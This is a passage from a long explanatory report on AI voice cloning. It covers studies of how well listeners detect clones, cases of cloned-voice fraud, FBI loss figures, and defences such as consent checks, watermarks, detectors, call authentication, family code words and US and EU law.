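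Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared recordings of 40 people with clones of their voices, each made from about four minutes of speech. They also included generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular. Each experiment had 50 British listeners. The table gives the percentage of clips that listeners called human.

| Voices in the experiment | Recordings of people | Clones | Generic AI voices |
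|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings and generic AI voices | 81 | – | 41 |
| Recordings and clones | 62 | 58 | – |
| All three | 72 | 70 | 39 |

Percentages of correct answers can mislead, because a listener who calls everything human gets every real recording right. Psychologists therefore use a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of synthetic voices called human)

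Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If listeners can't tell the voices apart, both shares are equal and d′ is 0. For the clones in the second row, d′ is 0.305 − 0.202, or about 0.1. For the generic voices in the first row, it is 0.88 − (−0.23), or about 1.1. Lavan and colleagues calculated d′ for each listener and got averages of 0.10 for the clones and 1.30 for the generic voices.

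The researchers removed breaths and noises from all the voices and regenerated any clone with an obvious fault, which probably made the clones more convincing. A fraudster can do the same before leaving a voicemail, but not during a live conversation.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played the same recordings and clones to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could hear each clip only once. The listeners classified 54 per cent of the clips correctly. They were almost as confident when they were wrong, averaging 3.74 out of 5, as when they were right, averaging 3.83.

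Listeners' explanations of how they decide don't help much either. Barrington and colleagues' participants often mentioned background noise, but the amount of noise had no significant effect on their results. In Ivory and colleagues' test, people who said they had listened for breathing did slightly better, which is odd because Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths. Practice with immediate feedback helps a little, but in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses without improving their answers.

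### Do people now distrust real voices?

The largest of these experiments was an online game. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players, who heard real speech and fakes from 138 systems. Müller had run a smaller version in 2021. The share of fakes that players correctly identified barely changed between the two versions, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but their accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent.

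Although the overall figure for fakes was stable, recognition rates differed greatly between systems. Players recognised 75 per cent of fakes from older designs such as Tacotron 2, but only 66 per cent from systems that predict audio tokens, such as VALL-E, and 61 per cent from commercial services.

Müller and Choong, one of whom also works for the voice company Resemble AI, conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine speech. The test itself could explain part of this change. At least some of the real recordings were new in 2026 and may have been harder to judge. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged the same 40 human recordings to be human 81 per cent of the time when they were mixed with generic AI voices, but 62 per cent of the time when they were mixed with clones. Convincing fakes make players doubt the real voices mixed in with them, even if those players still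 trust voices on the phone.

### Does it sound like this person?

In a separate experiment, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether both came from the same person. The two clips contained different sentences, and nobody told the listeners that some voices were synthetic. When a real clip was paired with a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" for 83 per cent of pairs. The figure was 100 per cent for two real clips of one person and 11 per cent for two people with similar voices.

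These clones were more convincing as copies of a person than as human speech. A listener may notice that a voice sounds slightly artificial and still think it belongs to the person it copies, especially if no one has suggested that it might be AI.

However, all the speakers were strangers to the listeners, and comparing two unfamiliar voices is a different task from recognising a daughter's voice after thirty years of conversations. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, review 12 earlier experiments. In one of them, by Barnekow and colleagues, listeners heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37 per cent of the time. The clone did not necessarily fool them the other 63 per cent of the time, because they could also answer "no idea".

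Cloned voices may make a worse impression on people who know the speaker. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones and recordings of their own voice and a friend's. They rated the clones as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or at best equal. Strangers who heard the same voices tended to prefer the clones. The result suggests that familiarity helps protect against deception, but participants were not asked to spot fakes, so it does not show that a friend would recognize a cloned voice on a call.

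The age of the person being impersonated may also matter. According to *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers*, people who compare two young voices, or two female ones, are biased towards saying that they belong to the same person. If the same bias affects memory of a voice, it would help a caller who poses as a grandchild. The evidence on gender is mixed, because listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study answered "same" more often for male voices.

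### How does a phone call differ from a listening test?

A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. This removes some of the detail that could reveal a clone and some that makes a real voice recognisable. *RVCBench (2026)* reports that a simulated phone line distorted cloned speech and that compression reduced its measured intelligibility. These were acoustic measurements, so they don't show whether listeners would be more or less suspicious of the clone. But people are used to hearing real relatives sound bad on the phone, and they may blame the line for a clone's faults.

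Short clips also help fraudsters. Barrington and colleagues' clips lasted 5.4 seconds on average, and listeners were more accurate with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 per cent for scripted speech, 77 per cent for spontaneous answers, and 83 per cent for clips with both. The spontaneous clips were mostly longer, so the researchers could not fully separate the two effects. When a caller plays a few seconds of crying and then takes over the conversation, the victim hears very little of the copied voice to judge.

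None of these experiments tested frightened listeners. Gohsen and colleagues came closest to testing people under pressure when they gave 30 listeners a simple memory task while they judged clones of newsreaders. The task did not generally make them less accurate. In a second experiment, the listeners watched news footage while judging the voices and did better. Mild distraction is very different from believing that someone has kidnapped your child, which would be hard to reproduce ethically in a laboratory.

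Most participants also knew that some of the voices were fake. Ivory and colleagues point out that people normally assume what they hear is genuine until something makes them suspicious, so detection rates may be substantially lower in everyday life.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tried to make the material more realistic. They wrote the openings of four scam calls, about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize, and scripted every "uh" and "um". Both AI voices and people read them in calm and urgent versions. Only 37.5 per cent of the answers from 22 listeners were correct, which is worse than guessing.

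This is weak evidence that people do worse with scam calls in general. The test used only two AI voices and two human speakers, and a person reading a scripted "um" may well sound artificial. Bhatti and colleagues also report a d′ of about zero, which doesn't fit a score so far below 50 per cent. The AI voices were generic, so the test does not cover clones of people the listeners knew.

The victim of a real call has some advantages over a listener in a test, who cannot ask questions and does not know how the supposed caller normally talks. In *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, a study from Hong Kong, one person rejected a caller who claimed to be a son, regardless of how the voice sounded, because the real son speaks Shanghainese at home.

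### Why did speaker verification fail so early?

Synthetic voices could pass speaker verification programs long before they could deceive people. In 1999 Takashi Masuko and colleagues in Japan tested a program that had rejected every human impostor. They imitated its customers with a hidden Markov model (HMM) synthesizer, using as little as one sentence from each customer, and the program accepted more than 70 per cent of the imitations. In 2012 Phillip De Leon and colleagues used HMM voices to test two newer types of program. Both made very few errors with human speakers but accepted over 81 per cent of the attempts made with synthetic voices. Most of these voices had a buzzy sound that a human listener would have recognized as synthetic.

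The verification programs failed because they measured little of what makes a voice sound artificial, such as the buzz. A typical program of the time cut speech into frames of a few hundredths of a second, described the balance of frequencies in each, and calculated how well the frames matched a statistical model of the customer's voice. An HMM synthesizer generates speech from a similar model, so its output tends to match the program's model of the customer.

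Developers had also designed the programs to tolerate poor sound, because a customer might have a bad line or a cold. They had tested the programs against other people, whose throats and mouths are shaped differently from the customer's, but not against machines. King says verification systems can be so vulnerable to synthetic speech that they need a separate countermeasure, in practice a program that detects it.

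Several British banks introduced voice identification for phone customers in the 2010s. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at Lloyds Bank with an ElevenLabs clone of his voice. He needed several attempts and had to give his date of birth. In November 2024 the BBC's Shari Vahl used a clone of her own voice to pass the voice checks at Santander and Halifax. These tests on the journalists' own accounts show that such an attack can work, but not how often criminals succeed.

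Lloyds replied to Cox that its voice check was optional, safer than questions about personal details, and only one layer of its security. The check may be safer than such questions, because criminals can also buy stolen personal details. But if it is only one layer, the bank no longer treats a matching voice as sufficient proof of identity. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorise large transfers.

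### Five cases, 2019 to 2026

In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. He thought he was talking to the chief executive of the German parent company, and he recognised the man's slight accent and the melody of his voice. The fraudsters rang again to ask for more, but he noticed that a promised refund had not arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, concluded that software had produced the voice, but published no recording for others to check.

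In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the call, and Paul Carpenter, a magician, used ElevenLabs to clone Biden's voice for $150. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

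New Hampshire also charged Kramer with about two dozen crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He did not deny arranging the call and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The dispute was about what election law covered. He argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all the charges it considered, but the acquittal did not cancel the federal fine.

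In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. They were trying to get into the accounts of their targets, who included other officials. In June someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least five people through the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a cable the State Department sent its diplomats in July. An official told reporters that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

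*Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports that in February 2026 fraudsters cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner, and a private bank transferred $108 million. Cole takes this from another outlet and gives few details, but if accurate, it would be one of the largest losses linked to a copied voice.

In May 2026 a man rang Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, and said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. She then heard what she took to be her panicked daughter saying "I'm so scared", before the man cut the voice off. She followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. Her daughter had been at work all day. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the local police are investigating. Del Mastro is certain about what she heard, but her account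 can't establish whether the voice was a clone or a woman crying into a phone.

### What did the FBI count?

The best-known official total comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which is based on reports from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. The FBI had not published such a figure before, so there is no trend yet. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the centre received 1,008,597 complaints in all. Those that referred to AI made up about 2 per cent of complaints and accounted for 4 per cent of losses.

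The FBI's 2025 total for AI-linked fraud counts only complaints in which the person filing mentioned AI, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. The total includes fake videos, pictures and written messages as well as voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* breaks the losses down by type of fraud, and the FBI's *IC3 brochure* gives the losses with and without AI.

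| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | over $30 million | $3 billion |
| Romance | over $19 million | $929 million |
| Relative in distress | just over $5 million | – |
| All types | $893 million | $20.9 billion |

Investment fraud makes up about 70 per cent of the $893 million in losses linked to AI, and calls from a supposed relative in distress make up about 0.6 per cent. Cloned voices may also play a part in investment fraud and other types, such as business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to make a company send money. The published totals don't show how large that part is, so the $893 million is not an estimate of the damage done by voice cloning.

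Investment fraud also explains why the average loss is so high in complaints that mention AI, at about $40,000 compared with $21,000 for all complaints. Someone who hands over their savings for months usually loses far more than a victim of a fake kidnapping.

By these figures, older people do not seem especially vulnerable to fraud that involves AI. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says they bore $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39 per cent. People over 60 reported a similar share of all losses, about $7.7 billion or 37 per cent.

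### Is the total too low or too high?

The FBI says its figures may be too low, because many victims do not realise that AI played a part. A victim fooled by a good clone has no reason to mention cloning. Many victims also never report the crime, because they are embarrassed or don't expect to get their money back.

Surveys reach some of these people. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimate that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. In their survey, 12 per cent of the reported scams involved AI or a deepfake, about five times the share in complaints to the FBI. But respondents are no better able than people who complain to the FBI to tell whether a voice was synthetic.

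The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud costs $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation assumes that online crime costs about seven times what people report, which raises the FBI's figure of $20.9 billion to $148 billion. Multiplying the $893 million in reported AI fraud by the same factor gives $6.3 billion. The estimate therefore seems to assume that people under-report AI fraud exactly as much as other fraud, and it contains no new evidence about AI.

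The count could also be too high. After years of news about voice cloning, some victims of ordinary impostors may assume the voice was cloned because it was so convincing. Some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster advertised an "AI trading" scheme, unless the FBI removed these. Even when the fraudster did use a cloned voice, the victim might have paid without it.

### A new cause of fraud, or a new tool for an old one?

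Callers posed as relatives long before anyone could clone a voice cheaply. Some say only "Mum, it's me" and let the victim supply the name. Older people in the Hong Kong study called this trick "guess who I am", and one recalled a 2016 call claiming that her eldest son owed money. Another said a caller sounded very similar to his son, and his wife agreed, but he did not say when this happened or mention AI. A frightened parent expects a crying child to sound different, so even a poor imitation can work.

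These calls were already profitable without voice cloning. Americans reported losing about $41 million to people posing as relatives and friends in one year in 2017–18, according to the Federal Trade Commission. That is about eight times the $5 million in the FBI's distress category for 2025, but it doesn't mean that such fraud has declined. The two agencies collect complaints differently, and the FBI's figure covers only cases in which the victim mentioned AI.

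Cole reports a recent fraud in Florida in which a resident received a voicemail in what the police say was the cloned voice of a senior officer at a county sheriff's office. In the same month, people in Georgia and Pennsylvania received similar calls about missed jury duty or arrest warrants, but the reports from those states do not mention cloning. Few people know what their sheriff sounds like, so a confident stranger may deceive them just as well without cloning.

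A copied voice makes more difference when the victim relies on the voice to check who is speaking. In early 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, suspected that a message from the chief financial officer was a scam. He dropped his doubts after a video call in which everyone else was a fake who looked and sounded like a colleague he knew, and he paid out about $25.6 million. Because he had doubted the written message, the faked faces and voices probably caused the loss. In the 2019 case, the head of the energy firm also relied on recognising his superior's voice.

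In the long run, automating scam calls may matter more than imitating a particular person's voice. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, a research system that combines a language model with a synthetic voice and holds scam conversations by itself. In controlled experiments, it persuaded a substantial share of people to give up sensitive information. Such a system does not need to clone anyone's voice, and it replaces human callers, whose time has limited how many people a gang could ring in a day.

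The evidence so far is consistent with voice cloning aiding an old kind of fraud in most family and police impersonations, and causing the fraud in some of the largest business cases. Better numbers would require recordings, but victims rarely record a call they believe is real. Without a recording, investigators can't tell a cloned voice from a good mimic or a poor phone connection.

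## What protects people from copied voices?

Companies and governments have put obstacles in the way of copying a voice, sending the copy over a network and deceiving a listener with it, but most of these hinder careless or law-abiding users more than determined criminals. The most dependable protection against a call from a supposed relative is to hang up and ring the relative's usual number, which needs no new technology.

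### Do cloning services check for consent?

A cloning service can refuse to copy a voice until the speaker agrees. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit product-testing organisation, published an assessment of six free or cheap services. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available recordings. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025) described the results to a US Senate subcommittee.

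| Service | Proof of consent | Account needs only a name or email address |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box or similar declaration | No |
| Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration | Yes |
| PlayHT | A ticked box or similar declaration | Yes |
| Lovo | A ticked box or similar declaration | Yes |
| Descript | A set phrase, spoken aloud | Yes |
| Resemble AI | A set phrase, spoken aloud | No |

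The researchers easily cloned the voice with all four services that required only a declaration. A spoken phrase is a better check because a stranger's public recordings are unlikely to contain it. Speech recognition can check the words, and speaker verification can check that the voice matches the sample. But synthetic voices have long been able to fool speaker verification. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) noted that the two stricter services were not foolproof.

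The test used one voice. It covered the services as they were in early 2025, and some may have changed since. It also doesn't show how many customers cloned a voice without permission.

Consumer Reports wants each service to ask for a recording of a unique script, which is harder to prepare for than a fixed sentence. It also recommends collecting customers' credit card details, which would not prevent cloning but would help investigators find out who made a clone. Other recommendations are to block the voices of politicians and celebrities, and to refuse text containing phrases that are common in scams. Filtering phrases is difficult to do well, because a novelist may have a good reason to make a character say "I've been in an accident". Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* adds that services with minimal safeguards may already be breaking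 American consumer protection law.

### Voice Engine and other models held back

Some companies have restricted access to their voice-copying models. In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which copies a voice from a 15-second sample. It used the model for ChatGPT's first voice mode and for a service that lets developers add speech to their products, but only with preset voices from professional actors. In March 2024, it let a small group of partners copy other voices. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) says that the partners had to get the speaker's explicit approval and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. OpenAI also watermarked the speech and monitored how partners used the model.

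OpenAI now sells voice copying more widely. According to its current documentation, only eligible customers can use it, and each organisation can make at most 20 voices. The speaker must record a set consent sentence word for word, or the service rejects the recording. That recording must also match the voice in the sample being copied, which can be up to 60 seconds long. The copied voices work with newer models such as GPT-Live-1.

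Any developer who uses OpenAI's paid service can also create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice", without a recording. OpenAI forbids developers from using the description to ask for a named person or a fictional character. This method is much less useful for impersonating a particular relative, but it would suit a caller posing as a bank clerk.

Meta also withheld the model and code of Voicebox, its 2023 speech system, because of the risk of misuse. King points out that someone could build a cloning tool from plenty of other open systems. XTTS-v2, which anyone could download in 2023, needed a clip of about six seconds, less than half of what Voice Engine needed. Qwen3-TTS now needs three seconds. A company that withholds its model avoids supplying criminals itself and gives banks and the public some time to prepare, but it can't stop the technique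 from spreading.

### How does a watermark work?

A watermark is a faint pattern that a program adds to synthetic speech so that another program can recognise it later. A simple version uses a secret sequence, w, of numbers that are each either +1 or −1 and look random:

marked sample = original sample + ε × w

Here ε is the strength of the mark. To check for the mark, a detector multiplies every sample by the matching number in the secret sequence and averages the results. The average is close to ε in marked speech and close to 0 in unmarked speech, where the positive and negative results roughly cancel out.

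Suppose the samples have a typical size of 1,000 and the mark has a strength of 10, which makes it 40 decibels quieter than the speech. Chance moves the average of N samples by about 1,000 / √N. With one second of speech at 24,000 samples per second, this error is about 6.5, so a result of 10 is weak evidence of a mark. With ten seconds, the error falls to about 2, and the mark stands out clearly. A clip may therefore be too short to identify.

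Newer systems replace the fixed sequence with two neural networks, one that adds the mark and one that finds it. WavMark, a research system that King describes, learns to make marks that survive compression, noise, echo and filtering. Marks are hard to preserve in a phone call because the narrow frequency range of a traditional line removes about three quarters of a pattern spread evenly up to 12,000 hertz.

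A watermark is good evidence that speech is synthetic, but its absence does not show that a human spoke. Some makers add no mark, and a detector recognises only the patterns it was built to find. Consumer Reports therefore wants every cloning company to offer a tool that identifies speech made with its own product. To check calls this way, a phone would need detectors from many companies. King considers watermarking a mature technology but says it is hard to know how many speech products use it.

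Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, weaken watermarking further. Someone who runs Qwen3-TTS or ZONOS3-Mini on their own computer can skip the watermark if the program adds it as a separate step after generating the speech. Developers can instead train a model to produce speech that already contains the watermark, but a user may be able to weaken it by training the model further. Watermarks therefore work best for services that run on a company's own servers, where the customer receives only the finished audio.

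RW-VoiceShield, another research system, uses a different kind of hidden signal to protect recordings of real people. It slightly alters a person's recording before they publish it, so that a voice conversion program makes a much worse copy. King says it is unclear whether such protection could work against every system. It also does not protect recordings that are already online.

### Why do detectors miss unfamiliar voices?

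An automatic detector does not need the maker's cooperation. It measures properties of the sound, and a classifier trained on real and synthetic speech uses those measurements to classify the speech as one or the other. The best entries in recent research contests combine several sets of measurements and several classifiers.

Most detectors look for tiny faults in the sound wave rather than odd stress or a wrong accent. In one experiment that King describes, researchers trained a detector on real speech that they had passed through neural audio codecs. It then recognised synthetic speech from a text-to-speech model it had never encountered, because that model also used a codec and the detector had learned to recognise the codec rather than the synthesis. This could become a problem if phone and video services start to compress ordinary calls with neural codecs, because real voices would then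 have the same traces.

A detector trained on the faults of earlier synthesis methods may miss speech from a new method, which can leave different faults. King calls this the hardest problem in the field. A speech recogniser also has to deal with people who weren't in its training examples, but their speech has much in common with those examples. Some detectors even failed on synthesis systems they had been trained on after researchers made small changes to those systems. Fakes collected from the internet are also much harder to detect than those that researchers make for their own tests.

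Classifiers can also learn to rely on accidental differences between their real and synthetic examples. In the data for two widely used contests, from 2019 and 2021, real recordings tended to have longer silences at the start and end than synthetic ones. A detector could score well by measuring the silence, but that method would be useless on a phone call. Researchers later trimmed the silences from the training data to keep detectors from relying on them.

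A detector can learn mainly what real speech sounds like and treat anything else as suspect. This makes it less dependent on knowing every synthesis method. But a person with a rare voice disorder or a very bad phone line may also sound unlike its examples of real speech. King expects every detector to label some genuine speech as fake.

### What if one call in 10,000 is copied?

Suppose a phone checks every call with a detector that catches 90 per cent of copied voices and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real ones. If one call in 10,000 contains a copied voice, a million calls include 100 copied voices and 999,900 real ones. The detector flags 90 of the copied voices and 9,999 of the real ones, so fewer than one warning in 100 is right.

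The general formula is:

share of warnings that are right = c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of calls with a copied voice, c is the share of those calls that the detector catches, and f is the share of calls with a real voice that it wrongly flags.

| Real voices wrongly flagged | False warnings per million calls | Correct warnings per million calls | Share of warnings that are right |
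|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 90 | 8 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 100 | 90 | 47 per cent |

Catching every copied voice would barely help, because only 100 of the 10,099 warnings, about 1 per cent, would be correct. Somebody who takes ten calls a day would get a false warning about every ten days and a call from a copied voice about once in 1,000 days. They would probably learn to ignore the warnings long before a correct one came.

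Nobody knows what share of calls use a copied voice, so the figure of one in 10,000 is only an illustration. The detector becomes more useful if the phone applies it only to suspicious calls. If one in 100 of those contained a copied voice, about 48 per cent of the detector's warnings would be correct.

Some synthetic voices on the phone are legitimate. People who have lost their speech can make calls with a copy of their own voice, and some call centres use software that changes their workers' accents. Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag these people along with the fraudsters.

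### Warnings on phones

Google's Scam Detection tries to recognise the fraud rather than the synthetic voice. Testing began on Pixel phones in the United States in November 2024, and Google later extended the feature to other countries. An AI model on the phone analyses the conversation and warns the user about patterns typical of scams, such as a supposed bank employee asking for an urgent transfer. The feature is off by default, and when active it beeps to alert the other person.

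This method doesn't depend on which system produced the voice, and it also works against human fraudsters. But it can miss a caller whose story sounds ordinary, and the victim may already be frightened by the time the phone has analyzed enough of the call to give a warning. Google does not apply it to calls from the owner's contacts. This reduces false alarms and protects privacy, but a call that falsely displays a relative's number could escape the check.

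Samsung introduced a similar warning on its Galaxy phones in South Korea in 2025, and brought Google's version to the Galaxy S26 in the United States in 2026. LG Uplus, a South Korean phone company, went further in 2025 by adding a synthetic voice detector to its call app. Apple took a simpler approach that year with iOS 26, in which an iPhone can ask unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before it rings. This discourages some automated calls, but a fraudster can give a false answer.

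### What does caller authentication check?

Fraudsters can make a call appear to come from someone else's number. If the screen shows "Mum" and the voice sounds like her, the victim has little reason to doubt the call. American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to make faking a number harder, and the largest had to introduce it by the end of June 2021.

The phone company where the call starts attaches a digital signature that covers the caller's number, the recipient's number and the time. It also gives the call a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number, a B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can block the call, label it or show that the number is verified.

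The grade a phone company gives a call doesn't depend on the voice. A fraudster who calls from their own number can get an A, the highest grade, while speaking in a copied voice. The system also depends on the company that signs the call being honest and careful. In 2024, Lingo Telecom gave an A to calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice, even though they displayed a number that did not belong to the caller.

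Older parts of the phone network can't carry the signature, and calls from abroad often arrive with a C or no signature at all. Calls and voice messages in apps such as WhatsApp and Signal don't go through the system. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, decided in February 2024 not to introduce a similar scheme for the time being.

### Calling back and agreed passwords

The person who answers a call can ask for something the caller couldn't get by copying a voice, such as a family code word. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor at the University of Cincinnati, recommends that families agree on one, Arshad reports. Hyun's research suggests that people are less guarded when a voice resembles one they know, so a second check should not depend on how the voice sounds.

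Consumer Reports collected accounts from its members that show how such checks work in practice. One woman heard a voice exactly like her grandson's but immediately knew the caller was not him, because he said "Gramma" and her grandson calls her "Gramma Beth". A parent heard what sounded like their daughter crying, then saw on a location-sharing app that she was at home. A grandfather was about to send money when he realised he would have heard from his grandson's mother if the trouble were real.

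Expertise helps less than one might expect. Another member had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence and still fell for a call from a supposed nephew, who knew family details and begged him not to phone the boy's father. A woman in New York was so sure she had heard her grandson that she did not believe the bank teller who told her she was being cheated. These accounts come from people who chose to reply, and nobody established whether software had produced the voices, though the checks would work equally well against a human mimic.

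Calling the relative back on a number the family already uses is the strongest of these checks, because a fraudster would have to control the relative's phone as well as copy the voice. Fraudsters try to prevent this by demanding secrecy and speed and telling the victim not to hang up. The relative may also not answer, and a frightened parent could take that as proof of the kidnapping. A code word helps in these cases because the victim can ask for it during the call, but it only works if both people remember it and the victim doesn't give it away. If the family hasn't agreed on a word, a question about a private shared memory can serve the same purpose.

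Companies can make such checks compulsory, so that they don't depend on one person staying calm. An employee asked to make a large transfer can call the manager on the number in the company directory, and a second person can approve the payment. Banks that identify customers by voice face the same problem. OpenAI said it showed Voice Engine to its partners partly to encourage banks to stop using voices for security.

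### American law

On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so businesses must first get the recipient's consent to use them in automated marketing calls. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law deliberately. A clinic can still use an AI voice to remind patients of an appointment if they have agreed to it, although news reports often described the ruling as a ban.

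The ruling carries less weight than it did in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts do not have to follow the Commission's interpretation of the Act. A court could therefore decide that AI voices are not "artificial" under the Act, although the word fits them fairly well.

Tennessee passed the first American state law aimed at AI copies of voices. The ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, protects everyone's voice, whether real or simulated. It lets people sue anyone who uses a voice without permission or supplies a tool whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies. A general cloning service can argue that it falls outside the law because most of its customers have lawful purposes. The law also applies only in Tennessee, so it is of little use against a fraudster in another country.

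American courts have protected famous voices since at least 1988, when a federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors who are not widely known, have tested how far the law protects people who aren't famous.

Lovo, one of the four companies that asked Consumer Reports only for a declaration, hired Lehrman and Sage through the website Fiverr. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400. They say they were told their recordings were for research or test scripts. In 2023 they heard what sounded like Lehrman's voice on a podcast about the dangers of AI, and they later found copies of both voices for sale on Lovo's service under invented names.

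In July 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo*. Copyright protects the recording itself but does not stop someone from making new sounds that imitate the voice in it. The judge allowed the actors to continue with their claims under New York's laws on privacy and deceptive business practices, and with their claim that Lovo had broken its contracts with them. The judge did not decide whether Lovo had done anything illegal, but the ruling suggests that an actor's best protection may be state law and a clear contract.

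### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES Act of 2026, a proposed federal law, would remove some of the differences between states. It would let people in the United States decide who may use a digital replica of their voice or appearance. According to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026), people could license this right during their lifetime but not sign it away permanently. The right would pass to their heirs and end no more than 70 years after their death.

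Under the bill, an online service that received a proper complaint would have to remove the replica as soon as feasible, but it would not have to search for replicas. The latest version also lets users contest a complaint and adds exceptions for libraries and research institutions. S&P Global reports that the bill would block future state laws on digital replicas but keep existing ones, so Tennessee's law would stay in force.

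This would help most with material that stays online, such as a fake song or an advertisement that uses a celebrity's voice. It would help less with a scam phone call that imitates a grandson, because there is nothing to remove and the victim usually doesn't know whom to sue.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September one of its sponsors, Senator Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the vote but fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz objected, although he had supported the bill in committee. He argued that it was not ready and could restrict free speech, including satire, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports. Blackburn denied that it threatened free speech, and Senator Chris Coons, another sponsor, said no AI bill was closer to being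 ready. As of early December, the bill has not become law.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio to mark the output in a form that software can read. It also requires organisations that publish deepfakes, which include convincing copies of real people's voices, to disclose that the material is artificial. Most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026).

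EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. As of early December, the duty is only days old for most existing voice services, which is too recent to show whether it works. Nobody has to go back and mark speech generated before 2 August, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

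Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that the European Commission published guidelines in July and has endorsed a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to comply. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

A mark that only software can read warns the person who answers the phone only if it survives the call and the phone or network checks for it. The duty to disclose deepfakes gives people a warning they can notice, but it does not cover individuals who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and fraudsters will not comply. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other requirements but not from Article 50. Their developers must therefore provide marking too, though they have little control over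 what users do with a downloaded model.

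## What do people expect of a machine that speaks?

For decades after 1978, people could hear that a talking device was a machine, so it did not need to tell them. A Speak & Spell buzzed, and the joins in an early telephone menu were audible within a sentence. The first Siri sounded better, but its users knew a machine was speaking because they had just asked their phone a question. Listeners lost both clues when they began receiving unexpected phone calls in a synthetic voice that sounded human.

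### The Google Duplex calls

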